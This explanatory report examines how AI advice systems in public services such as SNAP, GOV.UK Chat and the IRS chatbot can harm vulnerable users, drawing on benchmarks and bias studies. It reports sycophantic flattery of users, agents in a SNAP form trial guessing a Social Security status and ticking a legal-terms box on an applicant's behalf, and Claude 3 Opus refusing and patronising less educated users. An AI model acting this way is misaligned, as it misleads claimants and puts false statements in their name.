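# Harm to vulnerable people from AI advice in public services

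## What these systems do, who is vulnerable and what counts as harm

Governments, and the charities and companies that deliver services for them, increasingly use AI to answer questions about benefits, tax, health and money. Some systems answer the public directly, and others advise the staff who deal with the public. A correct answer can save someone an hour on hold, but a wrong one can cause them to lose money, miss treatment or break a rule they were trying to follow. Many of the people who ask have little money to spare.

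In this invented case, based on real rules, a woman in California receives SNAP, the US food assistance programme formerly called food stamps. Her brother gives her cash to repair her car. She asks an official chatbot whether she has to report the gift. The chatbot says no, so she doesn't report it. Months later the benefits office finds the deposit, calculates that it overpaid her, and asks her to repay the difference.

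*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a question that chatbots usually get right: whether a cash gift from family counts as income. It does, but the same chatbots can still answer that nobody needs to report it. Overpaid SNAP benefits are a federal debt under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Claims against households* (2011). The Colorado Department of Human Services' *Colorado SNAP Claims Handbook* (2025) requires staff to make a claim against the household when they find an overpayment "for any reason", above certain thresholds. North Carolina applies the same principle to overpayments that its own offices caused. NCDHHS's *FNS 810 Agency Error (AE) Claims* (2017) says the deciding factor is "not who made the mistake, but rather who used the benefits", and a hearing cannot cancel the debt. A recipient who was overpaid after following a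 chatbot's wrong answer would therefore probably have to repay, even if the agency accepted that its own chatbot had misled her.

### Advice to the public and advice to staff

The woman used an *advice system*, meaning software that answers a member of the public's questions about what to do. A *decision-support tool* gives a score, answer or suggestion to a staff member, who keeps the decision. Both kinds exist in benefits. The UK government's GOV.UK Chat is an advice system, as is the America.gov chatbot, which the US government launched on 29 September 2026 according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). The chatbot that the company Nava built for caseworkers in Los Angeles is decision support. (A caseworker is a person, in government or a charity, who helps clients find and claim services.)

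The US tax agency, the IRS, runs a chatbot for people who owe tax or have not filed a return. The decision-support equivalent would be a program that proposed repayment plans to a debt adviser. In mental health, *Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026) cites reviews that found language models in both roles, offering people conversation and support and helping clinicians with screening and diagnosis.

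The distinction matters because a decision-support tool leaves a trained person between the answer and the client. Gosciak and colleagues chose to study caseworkers partly because caseworkers can stop a bad answer before it reaches anyone. How much this protects clients depends on the task. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) ran a language model on case notes at a Canadian child welfare agency. The model could help track whether families were meeting their agreed goals, but it failed on cases that depended on a social worker's judgement, where practitioners most wanted help.

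### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

Most current chatbots run on a *large language model*, an AI system trained on text that writes answers to questions. The model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes

P(next token | all tokens so far, θ)

which is the probability of every possible next token given the conversation up to that point, with θ standing for the numbers that training has fixed. The software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. As Bertina and Shakeri stress, the basic training objective rewards a match with existing text, which is not the same thing as truth. Developers add further training to make answers more accurate and helpful, but nothing in this loop looks up the rule on cash gifts. The same loop produces *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. Someone who types "I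 don't have to report a gift from my brother, do I?" has already leaned on the scale.

With *retrieval-augmented generation*, the chatbot fetches official pages and then writes its answer from them. *GOV.UK Chat*, a record published in October 2025 by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes the procedure. The team starts with more than 700,000 pages, removes those likely to contain personal data, and keeps about 100,000. Software splits these at their headings into roughly 700,000 passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the user's question in the same way and finds the passages closest to it. The model then receives the question and those passages, with an instruction to ignore what it learned in training and use only the official text. A language model screens the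 draft, and the user sees the answer with links to the source pages.

This removes one large source of error, the model's hazy or outdated memory of the rules. Several others survive it:

- **The search fetches the wrong page.** The model sees only what the search returns. The team that built GOV.UK Chat reports, in Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), that searching by meaning copes well with varied phrasing but that "some edge cases remain".
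- **No public page contains the rule.** In the test conversation that accompanies Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, a set of SNAP questions for AI models, a Missouri resident asks how long leftover benefits stay on her card. Missouri removes them 274 days after issue, whether or not she uses the card. The model could not find this on the state's website, and the internal policy memos sit behind a password. It admitted the gap and advised her to plan for the stricter of two possible rules, which was about the best it could do.
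- **Nobody asks for the key fact.** When Vals AI let general-purpose models ask follow-up questions, their scores rose by about 24.5 percentage points on average. Web search added about 4.5.
- **The answer omits an exception.** Can a SNAP claimant deduct the cost of travel to a medical appointment? For most working-age adults, no. For a claimant who is over 59 or legally disabled, yes, as Gosciak and colleagues explain.

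AI advice that leaves out exceptions to benefit rules deserves more attention than it usually gets. These exceptions exist largely for people who are old, ill, disabled or caring for someone. An answer that gives only the general rule will therefore be right for most users but wrong for the people the exception protects, and these errors will barely lower an average accuracy score.

Not every official chatbot uses a language model. The IRS chatbot picks from preprogrammed responses, so it cannot invent a rule, but it can still fail to answer. The agency's watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), typed in 53 keywords and found that the chatbot did not recognise, or did not adequately answer, 44 of them. Some keywords produced a screen of computer code (TIGTA, *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications*, 2026).

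A *shared error* is one mistake repeated to everyone who asks the same thing, because the same system answers them all. The clearest example is a broken link in a preprogrammed chatbot. Language models repeat errors somewhat less consistently, since a small change in a question's wording can turn a wrong answer into a right one. Human staff make mistakes too, but their mistakes tend to differ from one person to another.

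### Who is vulnerable

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, defines vulnerability in a way that also works well for public services. Its *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (2021) defines a vulnerable customer as someone whose personal circumstances make them "especially susceptible to harm", particularly when a firm does not take appropriate care. The FCA treats vulnerability as a spectrum of risk with four drivers: health, life events (such as bereavement or job loss), resilience (the ability to withstand a financial or emotional shock) and capability (literacy, English, digital skills and knowledge of money). By its count, 46% of UK adults, about 24 million people, had at least one characteristic of vulnerability in February 2020, and most people will have one at some point, often without warning.

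From here on, a *vulnerable user* means someone whose circumstances make a wrong answer from software more likely or more harmful. A person who struggles to read or write English may leave out the fact that decides the case, or misread a correct reply. The harm can also differ between people who get the same wrong answer about the same gift. One claimant may repay the money out of savings, while another, already in debt, goes short of food.

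A higher chance of error and greater harm from an error need different remedies. Better translation helps a prosperous newcomer with little English, whose problem is the chance of error, but not a fluent native speaker with no savings, who needs a reliable answer or a debt that the agency can waive. Severe illness and bereavement often raise both the chance of error and the harm it does. Having little access to help or support, another item on the FCA's list, has a third effect, which is to make it less likely that anybody will notice the mistake.

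### From question to harm

A wrong answer leads to harm only through six steps, which the case of the woman with the cash gift can illustrate.

1. **Question.** She asks about "a gift" without giving the amount, or asks about something for which the system has no page.
2. **Answer.** The chatbot gives a wrong or incomplete reply instead of asking for more or declining.
3. **Belief.** She takes the reply as true.
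4. **Action.** She acts on it, which here means that she does nothing and reports nothing.
5. **Consequence.** The gift is big enough to change her entitlement, and the overpayment is more than she can easily repay.
6. **Correction.** Nobody spots the error in time, and no later process undoes it.

Any one of several things would protect her. The chatbot might ask how much the gift was and who gave it. She might doubt the answer and phone the office. The gift might be too small to matter, or a caseworker might ask about it at her next interview, before the debt has grown.

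Users can err by following a system's advice when it is wrong (*over-reliance*) or ignoring it when it is right (*under-reliance*). They have little basis for judging the advice, because someone who knew the rule well enough to do so would not have needed to ask. Bertina and Shakeri cite research in which people relied on surface cues such as fluent language, professional design and a confident tone. Warnings may not change this much. In *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a SNAP chatbot to ten people who had applied for the programme and told them it could be wrong. Five accepted its answers without wanting to check them. The sample is tiny, but the result is relevant to GOV.UK Chat, which relies on the same safeguard: a notice about possible errors, and links that users are supposed to follow.

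A claimant can appeal a decision, such as a cut to her benefit, but a chatbot's answer is not a decision. If the answer is wrong, she has nothing to appeal until it leads to one. Under the heading of appeals and review, DSIT wrote only that GOV.UK Chat neither makes nor assists decisions.

The arithmetic of the chain is reassuring at first sight. If each link fails with some probability, given that the earlier ones have failed, then the chance of harm is the product of the six:

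P(harm) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

If each of the six links fails half the time, independently of the others, harm follows in 1 case out of 64, or 1.6%. But the failures cluster in the same people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each link fails 20% of the time for half of the users and 80% of the time for the other half. The average for every link is still 50%, but harm reaches about 13% of users, nearly all of them in the second group. Measuring average error, average trust and average loss in separate studies and then multiplying them therefore gives far too low a figure.

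### The forms that harm takes

Behind nearly every form of harm there is a choice that looked sensible given the answer.

| Form of harm | The choice behind it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entitlement never claimed | Not applying, or not asking for a deduction | A disabled claimant never deducts her fares to the hospital and gets less each month |
| Deadline missed | Waiting | A Missouri resident thinks that each purchase restarts the clock, and loses old benefits after 274 days |
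| Debt or penalty | Not reporting a change | The woman with the cash gift |
| Law broken | Doing what the answer described as allowed | A taxpayer files an inaccurate return |
| Care delayed | Staying at home | A man with chest pain decides to see how he feels tomorrow |
| Distress | Taking an alarming or cold reply as final | A tenant believes, wrongly, that she will lose her housing support |
| Giving up | Closing the chat and not trying elsewhere | A debtor meets the same menu for the third time and stops asking about a payment plan |

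These harms can overlap. Failing to report a change to SNAP can end someone's benefits or, at worst, lead to a criminal fraud charge, so one omission may result in both a debt and a broken law. Distress is an exception to the six-link rule because a frightening answer can hurt someone as soon as they believe it, before they act on it. Government miscalculations have also produced false welfare debts without any bad advice.

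The harm in the last row often begins when a system withholds an answer. *Abstention* means declining to answer a question the system cannot answer reliably, and developers generally consider it the safe option. The Government Digital Service holds that a partial answer, or none, is better than a misleading one, which is reasonable, but a system can also fail to answer a simple question. Kowalczyk's *'Active listening' for chat interfaces* shows a system with access to all GOV.UK content being asked "What is the State Pension age?" It replied that it had no specific information and linked to a checking tool, although the answer for most people at the time was 66. In later pilots, GOV.UK Chat answered 88% of the questions within its scope, according to Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots*, leaving roughly one in eight unanswered.

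Whether a refusal does harm depends on what comes next. A refusal that gives the user a working phone number answered by a person only delays help, while one that offers no other route can leave the user without it. Some users are more likely to reach a dead end. For example, the Spanish version of the IRS chatbot had no search box, so Spanish speakers could choose only from the preset options. The IRS also offers live chat with staff, and the number of people who left before reaching anyone rose from 33,781 in 2023 to 103,057 in 2024. TIGTA could not establish why, because the IRS does not record the reasons and its chat data are unreliable.

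An answer does harm only if it leaves the person worse off than they would have been without the system. That baseline, called the *counterfactual*, might be a long phone queue, a human error or no help at all, and it is often poor. TIGTA's staff did not get full assistance on 30 of their 91 unannounced visits to IRS walk-in offices during the 2025 filing season (Bramwell 2026, *TIGTA Made 91 Surprise Visits to IRS Taxpayer Assistance Centers*). Vals AI notes that callers to state SNAP offices routinely wait more than an hour. A chatbot with a noticeable error rate might still be better for some questions and some people.

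### Administrative burden

Much of what a chatbot could improve or worsen is *administrative burden*, the learning, paperwork and stress involved in obtaining a public service. The public policy scholars Donald Moynihan, Pamela Herd and Hope Harvey set out its three components in 2015. *Learning costs* are the effort of finding out what exists, who qualifies and how to apply. *Compliance costs* are the time and money spent on forms, documents and appointments. *Psychological costs* are stress, stigma and the loss of control over one's own affairs.

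All three keep eligible people away. Jo and colleagues cite research in which about half of those eligible for SNAP wrongly thought they were ineligible, though this figure probably describes eligible people who had not claimed. In the same research, 27% of people who were likely eligible but did not participate named stigma as a barrier. A chatbot could help with both problems because it can explain a rejection letter at any hour, and several applicants whom Jo and colleagues interviewed expected to ask it things they would be embarrassed to ask an official.

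They also described burdens that the old system did not impose. Some worried that software would apply the rules more strictly than a caseworker would. Others wanted to learn who would see their data before they typed in a case number. The participants were confident users recruited from an online forum, and nine of the ten had a university degree, so these burdens may well be heavier for people with weaker reading or digital skills. Checking the chatbot's answers also takes work. One applicant, unsure whether to trust an answer, planned to look for the official website and then call the SNAP office, where she said she had previously spent an hour on hold.

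## Benchmarks of answers about benefits and public services

Researchers use benchmarks to estimate how often chatbots' answers are right, which matters to people who cannot check the answers themselves. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions that researchers put to many AI models and mark the same way each time. Two benchmarks from 2026 deal directly with public services. Public Benefits Bench covers SNAP in the United States, and CitizenQuery-UK covers the whole range of British government guidance.

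### How answers become a score

Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, began building Public Benefits Bench in March 2026. The benchmark contains 459 SNAP scenarios from all 50 states, Guam and the Virgin Islands. Each scenario has a short opening question, such as whether a one-time work bonus affects eligibility in Indiana, and facts about the person asking, such as the size of the bonus, which come out only if the conversation reaches them. Each scenario also has a *rubric*, a list of about seven points that a reliable answer should cover. SNAP policy experts checked the rubrics. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, passes or fails the answer on each point.

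The *pass rate* is the share of all those points that a model's answers cover, not the share of answers that are right. Vals AI itself confused the two in June 2026, when it wrote that people would get incorrect answers nearly 30% of the time. With seven points to a question, a model that passes 77% of the points could miss one or two in every answer and never give a complete one. It could also cover every point in 77% of its answers and none in the rest.

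Every point also counts equally, regardless of its importance. The notes for the Missouri question about leftover benefits list five points, including the rule that the state removes benefits after 274 days and a warning that large balances attract thieves. Omitting the rule can cause a claimant to lose her food money, while omitting the warning will probably do no harm. The published answer to that question passed three of the five points. Vals AI hopes to sort questions by their stakes in a later version, which would help a good deal.

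The marking also adds some error. In a trial on 124 points from only 20 answers, the AI judge's marks matched those of the human experts 80.6% of the time. It failed 15 points that the experts had passed and passed 7 that they had failed, so the true pass rates may be a few percentage points higher than the published ones.

CitizenQuery-UK relies on software at almost every stage (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026, *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*). Researchers from the Open Data Institute in London and its partners collected 2,781 pages from GOV.UK and had a language model write both the questions and the expected answers from them. This gave 22,066 pairs on 16 subjects, from benefits to driving. The team modelled the questions on posts in online forums, so that they would read like questions from people rather than search terms, and gave each one an invented asker with an age, income, education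 and level of digital skill. Three people checked a sample of 100 pairs twice.

To score a model, software splits the expected answer into K separate facts and the model's answer into N separate claims. A small language model then counts the claims that the expected answer supports, S. The score combines two quantities:

precision = S / N

recall = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

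Unsupported claims lower precision, and missing facts lower recall. If the expected answer has 6 facts and 9 of the model's 12 claims have support, precision is 0.75, recall is 1 and the score is 0.86.

Without worked examples, the eleven models in the study averaged between 0.75 and 0.87. They included Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 3 Flash, several versions of ChatGPT, and models from the Llama and Qwen families that anyone can download. Most were tested on 7,355 of the questions, and the ChatGPT models were tested on 500. None searched the web.

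I would not put much weight on these exact averages if one were choosing a system by them, and neither should a government department.

The method treats every expected answer as perfect, but some contain errors. One published pair concerns an employer who cannot afford to pay an employee's tax refund. The expected answer says the wait is usually three weeks, "but it can take up to 10 days", which is shorter. The supposed employer is also under 18.

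The marking may also be generous. Claude 4.5 Haiku's answers contained about 17 more claims on average than the expected answers, which are roughly 80 words long. For Haiku to average 0.87, the marking model must have counted at least 77% of its claims as supported. Eighty words could hardly support so many claims unless the claims repeated one another or the small marking model wrongly accepted some. However, Majithia and colleagues report that human checks on a sample of 100 outputs agreed well with the software.

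### What follow-up questions are worth

For its main study, Vals AI ran 12 models on 230 of the SNAP scenarios, a random subset that it keeps for published results. Each model worked under four conditions, with and without web search, and with either a single reply or a full conversation. The average pass rates were:

| | No web search | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Single reply | 28.2% | 32.7% |
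| Conversation | 52.7% | 58.4% |

Conversation raised scores by about 25 points, enough for the weakest model in conversation (41.0%) to beat the strongest model that had web search but only one reply (40.6%). Vals AI likens this to benefits work, where a well-conducted interview is the best way to get a case right.

The gain depends heavily on how the questions are set up. In the June version of the benchmark, Vals AI found that conversation added only 7.6 points and web search 6.9. Scores for conversations hardly changed between the two versions, while scores for single replies fell by about 15 points. One would expect this if the newer version left more of the claimant's circumstances out of the opening question, though Vals AI does not give this as the reason. If it is the reason, follow-up questions matter most to people who give the least detail in their first message.

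GPT-5.5 plays the claimant in these conversations and follows its instructions almost perfectly. In the Missouri conversation, the simulated claimant, not the model under test, asked most of the follow-up questions, including whether a declined payment counts as using the card and what date falls 274 days after a deposit on 10 May. Its instructions also listed what a good answer should cover, which a real claimant would not have, so it may have steered models towards those answers. Some of the 25 points are therefore probably due to an unusually good claimant rather than to good questions from the chatbot.

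### One missing fact, worked through

Follow-up questions can matter a great deal. For example, a SNAP claimant might ask, "Can I deduct my bus fares to the hospital?" without mentioning her age or whether she is disabled, and the answer depends on both.

| The claimant | Correct answer | What a plain "no" does |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 45, not disabled | No | Nothing |
| Aged 45, legally disabled | Yes | She loses the deduction |
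| Aged 67 | Yes | She loses the deduction |

Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 people ask this question, that 30 of them are over 59 or disabled, and that the deduction is worth $20 a month to each of those 30. A chatbot that always answers "no" is right 70% of the time, but all of its errors affect older or disabled people, and each error costs the person $240 a year.

A chatbot could instead give the rule and the exception together, which is correct for all 100 people. But each person must then decide whether she counts as disabled, and someone with a long illness may meet the legal definition without thinking of herself that way. Asking "How old are you, and do you receive any disability benefits?" takes one more message and makes that mistake less likely.

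The chatbot also needs her exact age, not just whether she considers herself old. SNAP's general work requirements stop at 60, but a separate time limit for some adults now applies through age 64, as All Tech Is Human's *The Missing Ingredient in Government AI* points out. At 62, she is old enough to deduct her bus fares and be exempt from the general work requirements, but her age alone does not exempt her from the time limit.

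The same failure occurred in Britain. When a small charity asked about its tax deadline, the model Qwen3-32B gave the standard date for Self Assessment, the UK's system of personal tax returns. According to the Open Data Institute, the response included no question about the charity's legal form, which determines both the return it must file and the deadline.

### Where the answers go wrong

The experts who worked on Public Benefits Bench found three patterns in the failures.

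Models struggled most consistently with local procedure. A claimant who has missed an interview needs to know how her office reschedules one, but often neither the federal manuals nor the state's website explains this. A better model alone cannot fix the problem, because the information is not public. Vals AI recommends that states publish more of their procedures or build chatbots that draw on their internal manuals. Yet the median pass rate was similar whether the state ran the programme (59.9%) or its counties did (57.9%).

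Models also had trouble with recent rule changes. A federal law of July 2025 expanded SNAP's work requirements and restricted eligibility for non-citizens. Models did worse on immigrant eligibility than on exceptions to the work requirements. Vals AI suspects that people discussed the work requirements more in public, so the models' training text covered them more. This can only be part of the explanation, since the models could also search the web.

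Accuracy fell again when several rules interacted. To calculate how much a self-employed parent receives, a model has to determine who belongs to the household, what counts as income, which costs can be deducted from it and which limit the state applies. An error at any stage carries through to the final figure.

These systems have long given incomplete answers. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* describes tests between June 2024 and February 2025 of chatbots that are now well out of date. On a scale of 1 to 5, their answers about SNAP and Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, averaged between 4.0 and 5.0 for relevance but only 2.0 to 3.1 for completeness, depending on the type of question. The two people who scored the answers were not experts in the states' policies.

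In the British examples, some models stated rules that do not exist. The Open Data Institute reports that GPT-OSS-20B described Guardian's Allowance as a benefit for the guardian of a child who had died. It is actually for people raising a child whose parents have died, and someone eligible who believed the model would not claim it. Llama 3.1 8B told a parent that adding an ex-partner's name to a birth certificate always required a court order, which would have caused needless expense and worry. Qwen3-32B told a pregnant woman that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it is not available.

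Pass rates for individual SNAP topics are less informative than they look, because some are based on very few questions. Models averaged 86.1% on certification periods (how long an award lasts before renewal) and 41.2% on denials, but the first figure comes from two questions and the second from three. The average for certification periods was 66.7% in the June version. Running more models does not make these figures more reliable, because every model answers the same few questions. Only four topics have at least 20 questions each: income, work requirements, household composition and the payment card. Their averages differ little, ranging from 54.8% to 60.3%.

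Some of the topics that matter most to vulnerable users have the fewest questions. The published results include four questions about disability, six about citizenship and immigration status, and six about fraud. Models averaged 41.5% on the fraud questions, which is worrying, but six questions are too few to show how serious the problem is.

### Newer models are not always better

Claude Opus 5 led Public Benefits Bench on 12 October 2026 with 76.93%. It was still first, at 77%, in Vals AI's *Independent AI evaluation for government*, which lists an event from 12 November. The top score in the original study was 68.1%, so models have improved, but several developers' newer models score lower than their predecessors.

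| Older model | Newer model | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5: 76.9% | Claude Opus 5.5: 70.6% | −6.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol: 66.5% | GPT-6 Sol: 56.6% | −9.9 |
| Grok 4.6: 66.9% | Grok 4.7: 65.6% | −1.2 |
| Claude Fable 5: 70.4% | Claude Fable 5.1: 74.9% | +4.5 |

Some of these differences are due to chance. If a model's scores on single questions typically vary by about 30 points, an average over 230 questions has a standard error of about 2 points. The Grok result could therefore be chance, but the drop from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol is too large to dismiss as chance. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Claude Opus 5 even though it worked for 80 minutes per question rather than 30, so newer models doing less work doesn't fully explain the lower scores.

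An agency whose chatbot switches automatically to its supplier's latest model could therefore make its advice worse without noticing. To prevent this, it would need to rerun its own test questions before each switch. Majithia and colleagues also warn against long contracts for a single model, because developers keep overtaking one another.

The leading score is also a poor guide to the answers a claimant gets on her phone. Vals AI notes that many of the best models require paid subscriptions and considers even 13 minutes per question impractical. However, faster and cheaper models do not score far below the leader. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 65.3% in a little over three minutes, and MiMo V2.6 Pro scored 68.9% at 8 cents per question, compared with $3.95 for Claude Opus 5.

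### Models that almost never decline

The models in the British study declined to answer between 0% and 1.6% of questions, depending on the model and the instructions. These figures may be too high, because the software that detected refusals wrongly flagged about one valid answer in 150. GOV.UK Chat's rate is far higher, at roughly one in eight.

Every question in CitizenQuery-UK came from a GOV.UK page that contained the answer, so an ideal model would have answered them all. But the models also answered when they were badly wrong. ChatGPT 5.2 had a median score of 0.96 but a mean of 0.81, which implies that most of its answers were close to perfect and a minority were very poor. It declined only 0.2% of the questions, so a user who had been getting good answers would have had no warning of a poor one.

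Prompting a model to be brief does not clearly help. When Majithia and colleagues showed the eleven models three examples of concise answers, six made fewer claims, and five of those six scored lower. Most of the drops were around 0.01, but Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.84 to 0.80. Like the Government Digital Service, the Open Data Institute prefers refusals, and it concludes that "no advice is better than bad advice" for questions like these.

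### When the software fills in the form

An AI *agent* is a system that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser, so it can complete an application as well as explain one. Propel's *Can AI Agents Help People Apply for SNAP?*, evidently from 2026, describes a trial of two agents, ChatGPT Agent and Claude Cowork, on the SNAP websites of California and Florida. Propel, a US benefits technology company, calls the trial an initial exploratory test and "not a proper reproducible evaluation". The trial involved no real applicants, and no applications were submitted.

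The testers invented a single woman with no income and $5,000 in the bank, supplied nine facts about her, and told the agents to fill in the form without submitting it. Both agents found the right website and programme, but then started to guess. The phone number had an extra digit because of a typing error, and both entered the first ten digits, even though Claude had noticed the problem. When asked for a Social Security number, which the testers had not supplied, ChatGPT wrote that the applicant did not have one, while Claude wrote that she had applied for one and was waiting for it. Both ticked the box confirming that she had read the legal terms.

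Claude detected that the balance on a bank statement did not match the one on the form, which could have saved a real applicant from a query or a delay. ChatGPT successfully uploaded the statement. But neither finished the application within an hour without help, and Claude froze Florida's website while trying to use a drop-down menu.

Agents will probably get better at using menus. Their guessing is a more serious problem, because the applicant loses the chance to doubt an answer or decide against acting on it. An agent can enter a false statement on a government form in her name. If the office later questions the entry, she will have to explain something she did not write and may never have seen.

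The potential benefit is also large. Propel reports that 17 million people lost Medicaid for procedural reasons, such as incomplete paperwork, when states resumed checking eligibility after the pandemic. An agent that asked about the phone number instead of guessing could help people like them.

### Belief and action

Benchmarks measure only the answer, which is one of the six steps between a question and harm. They do not show whether people believe the answer. At the launch of the British study, Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact saw a risk both in the errors and in people's trust in plausible answers, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*.

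How much users trust a chatbot can matter more than how accurate it is. Suppose one chatbot is wrong 20% of the time, but 90% of its users check its answers and catch any mistake. It misleads 2 people in 100. Another is wrong only 5% of the time, but its users have learned to rely on it and nobody checks, so it misleads 5 in 100. A benchmark of accuracy would rank the second chatbot far higher.

Neither benchmark includes a score for human staff on the same questions, so the results can't be used to compare the models with the help people would otherwise get. Researchers have to observe people who receive the answers to find out what they do with them.

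## Tests that change who is asking

An average score can hide differences between users. Two people may need the same fact about a benefit, but one may get a worse answer because she left school early, writes in a second language, rambles or contradicts herself. Researchers look for such gaps by varying the user while keeping the information she needs the same. Some describe the user to the model, some reword her question, and others use software to simulate her in a conversation.

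### The same question with a different biography

The best-known test comes from the MIT Center for Constructive Communication. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short biographies before multiple-choice questions and compared the models' answers with those they gave without a biography. The test used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ. One biography describes a neuroscientist from Boston, and another describes Alexei, who had little schooling in his Russian village, fishes, mends old cars and writes broken English.

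The three models, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, are now well out of date. The cleanest comparison uses biographies with the same hobbies and very similar wording, which differ only in education and country. The percentages of correct answers on SciQ were:

| Biography | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 95.6 | 88.7 |
| American, highly educated | 95.4 | 94.1 | 67.4 |
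| American, little education | 96.2 | 91.7 | 74.3 |
| Iranian, highly educated | 96.0 | 94.8 | 77.0 |
| Iranian, little education | 95.4 | 69.3 | 66.0 |

The study is best known for its results on Claude 3 Opus, whose accuracy fell by 26 points for the Iranian with little education, and by 12 points on TruthfulQA. GPT-4's accuracy barely changed with these biographies, though it fell by two or three points on SciQ for less educated users in another set. Llama 3 did worse with every biography, and worse for the highly educated American than for the less educated one, so a bias against less educated people cannot explain its results. Such a small model may simply do worse when the prompt contains any extra text.

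Claude also refused less educated foreign users more often, declining 10.9% of their questions, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography and 3.01% for less educated Americans. It would not tell the Russian villager when in the cycle ovulation usually occurs, though it answered this question for others. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.74% of those to less educated users, compared with less than 1% of those to highly educated users.

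The test's design may explain some of this. When asked how to invest and beat inflation, Claude replied, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." It seems to have answered wrongly because it mistook the biography for a character to play. But other refusals plainly addressed the user and cited his limited experience. Poole-Dayan and colleagues accept that their invented biographies are caricatures and that people rarely introduce themselves this way.

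### Stored notes and earlier conversations

Chatbots can still collect a good deal of information about their users. Some store details from one conversation to use in the next, a feature that worried the MIT team, according to MIT News' *Study*. An official chatbot that asks people to log in could have their age, language and benefit history before they type anything.

*Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested this on newer models, including versions of Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude Haiku. The researchers added one line to the model's stored notes, for instance that the user had left school at 15, had a low income, had dyslexia or spoke English as a second language. They then counted how often the answer left out information that the user's decision depended on. They had predicted a rise of at least 10 percentage points for Gemini and DeepSeek, but the largest rise was 8 points, for Gemini with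 the second-language note, and most of the others were indistinguishable from zero. Still, Gemini's baseline was 16%, so a rise of 8 points would mean 50% more omissions.

A stored preference for brevity had a far larger effect, raising Gemini's rate of omission from 16% to 64%. Someone with dyslexia who reads slowly has a good reason to ask for short answers. Even if the chatbot doesn't treat her differently because of her dyslexia, it may leave out an exception that applies to her because she once asked for short answers.

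Earlier messages in a conversation can also change a model's answers, even when no profile is stated. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) added the same yes-or-no questions to the end of 8,011 real conversations from 1,396 people. The benefits questions included every fact needed to decide eligibility, and gender was irrelevant. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B were both less likely to tell women and non-binary people that they qualified. On medical questions, the models were less likely to advise older people to see a doctor about the same symptoms.

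With so many conversations, even a tiny difference is statistically significant. The benefits answers probably shifted by no more than two or three percentage points on average, much less than the effect of leaving out a key fact. Any one claimant would find a shift that small hard to notice, and an agency would find it only by comparing groups.

### Everyday words and second languages

In retrieval-augmented generation, a claimant's wording can affect whether the system finds the right official page before the language model answers. People in need seldom use official terms. Sapru (2026), in *The Vocabulary Gap Is an Equity Gap*, wrote 25 questions about US benefits twice, once in an agency's language and once in everyday language. Someone who writes "my heat is about to get shut off" needs a page about the Low Income Home Energy Assistance Program, whose name shares almost no words with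 the question.

A standard keyword search put the right passage among its first five results for all 25 questions in official wording, but for only 11 of the everyday versions. Adding a short list that matched everyday terms to official ones raised that number to 20. Sapru wrote both the list and the questions, so real users would probably gain less. Systems that search by meaning, as GOV.UK Chat does, should also do better with everyday wording, but Sapru did not test any.

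Language models handle misspellings fairly well. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a model translate Chinese users' requests into English at different levels of fluency, then gave 5,000 of the results to 34 models that anyone can download. The models did not copy the spelling and grammar mistakes, but they gave somewhat worse answers to less fluent requests. Improving a single aspect of the writing by one step on a four-step scale was associated with answers scoring 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point quality scale. Answers from a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher, so writing that is weak in several respects could lower answer quality more than using a much smaller model would.

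Part of that gap comes from missing information. Zhou and colleagues counted vague content as one form of low fluency, and no model can fully answer a vague request. Their tasks were also writing tasks, such as editing and drafting letters, where quality is partly a matter of taste.

Models differ widely in how much less truthful their answers are when people ask in a language other than English. *KatotohananQA* (2025) compares answers to the same truthfulness questions in English and Filipino. The models averaged 94.72% in English and 83.87% in Filipino, but GPT-5 did equally well in both. DeepSeek's models and Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped the most. An agency that tests its chatbot only in English could therefore choose a cheaper model without learning that it answers less truthfully in other languages.

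Benefits chatbots have had more basic problems. Researchers at the Rutgers School of Communication and Information checked the SNAP websites of all 50 states and six territories. Only 11 had a chatbot, and only four of those offered Spanish. According to the New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Insights from an Audit of SNAP Websites' Chatbot Services* (2024), some chatbots could not tell "when" from "how" in Spanish and gave links to pages in English instead, and one could not interpret the word "SNAP".

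The audit dates from 2024, and states have probably changed their chatbots since. *Advancing Language Equity in Chatbot Design for New Jersey's Public Services* (New Jersey State Policy Lab, 2026) still describes uneven performance in Spanish, and New Jersey's SNAP site still had no chatbot. The audit did not measure how many Spanish speakers gave up or whether they would have done better by phone.

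### Users who contradict themselves

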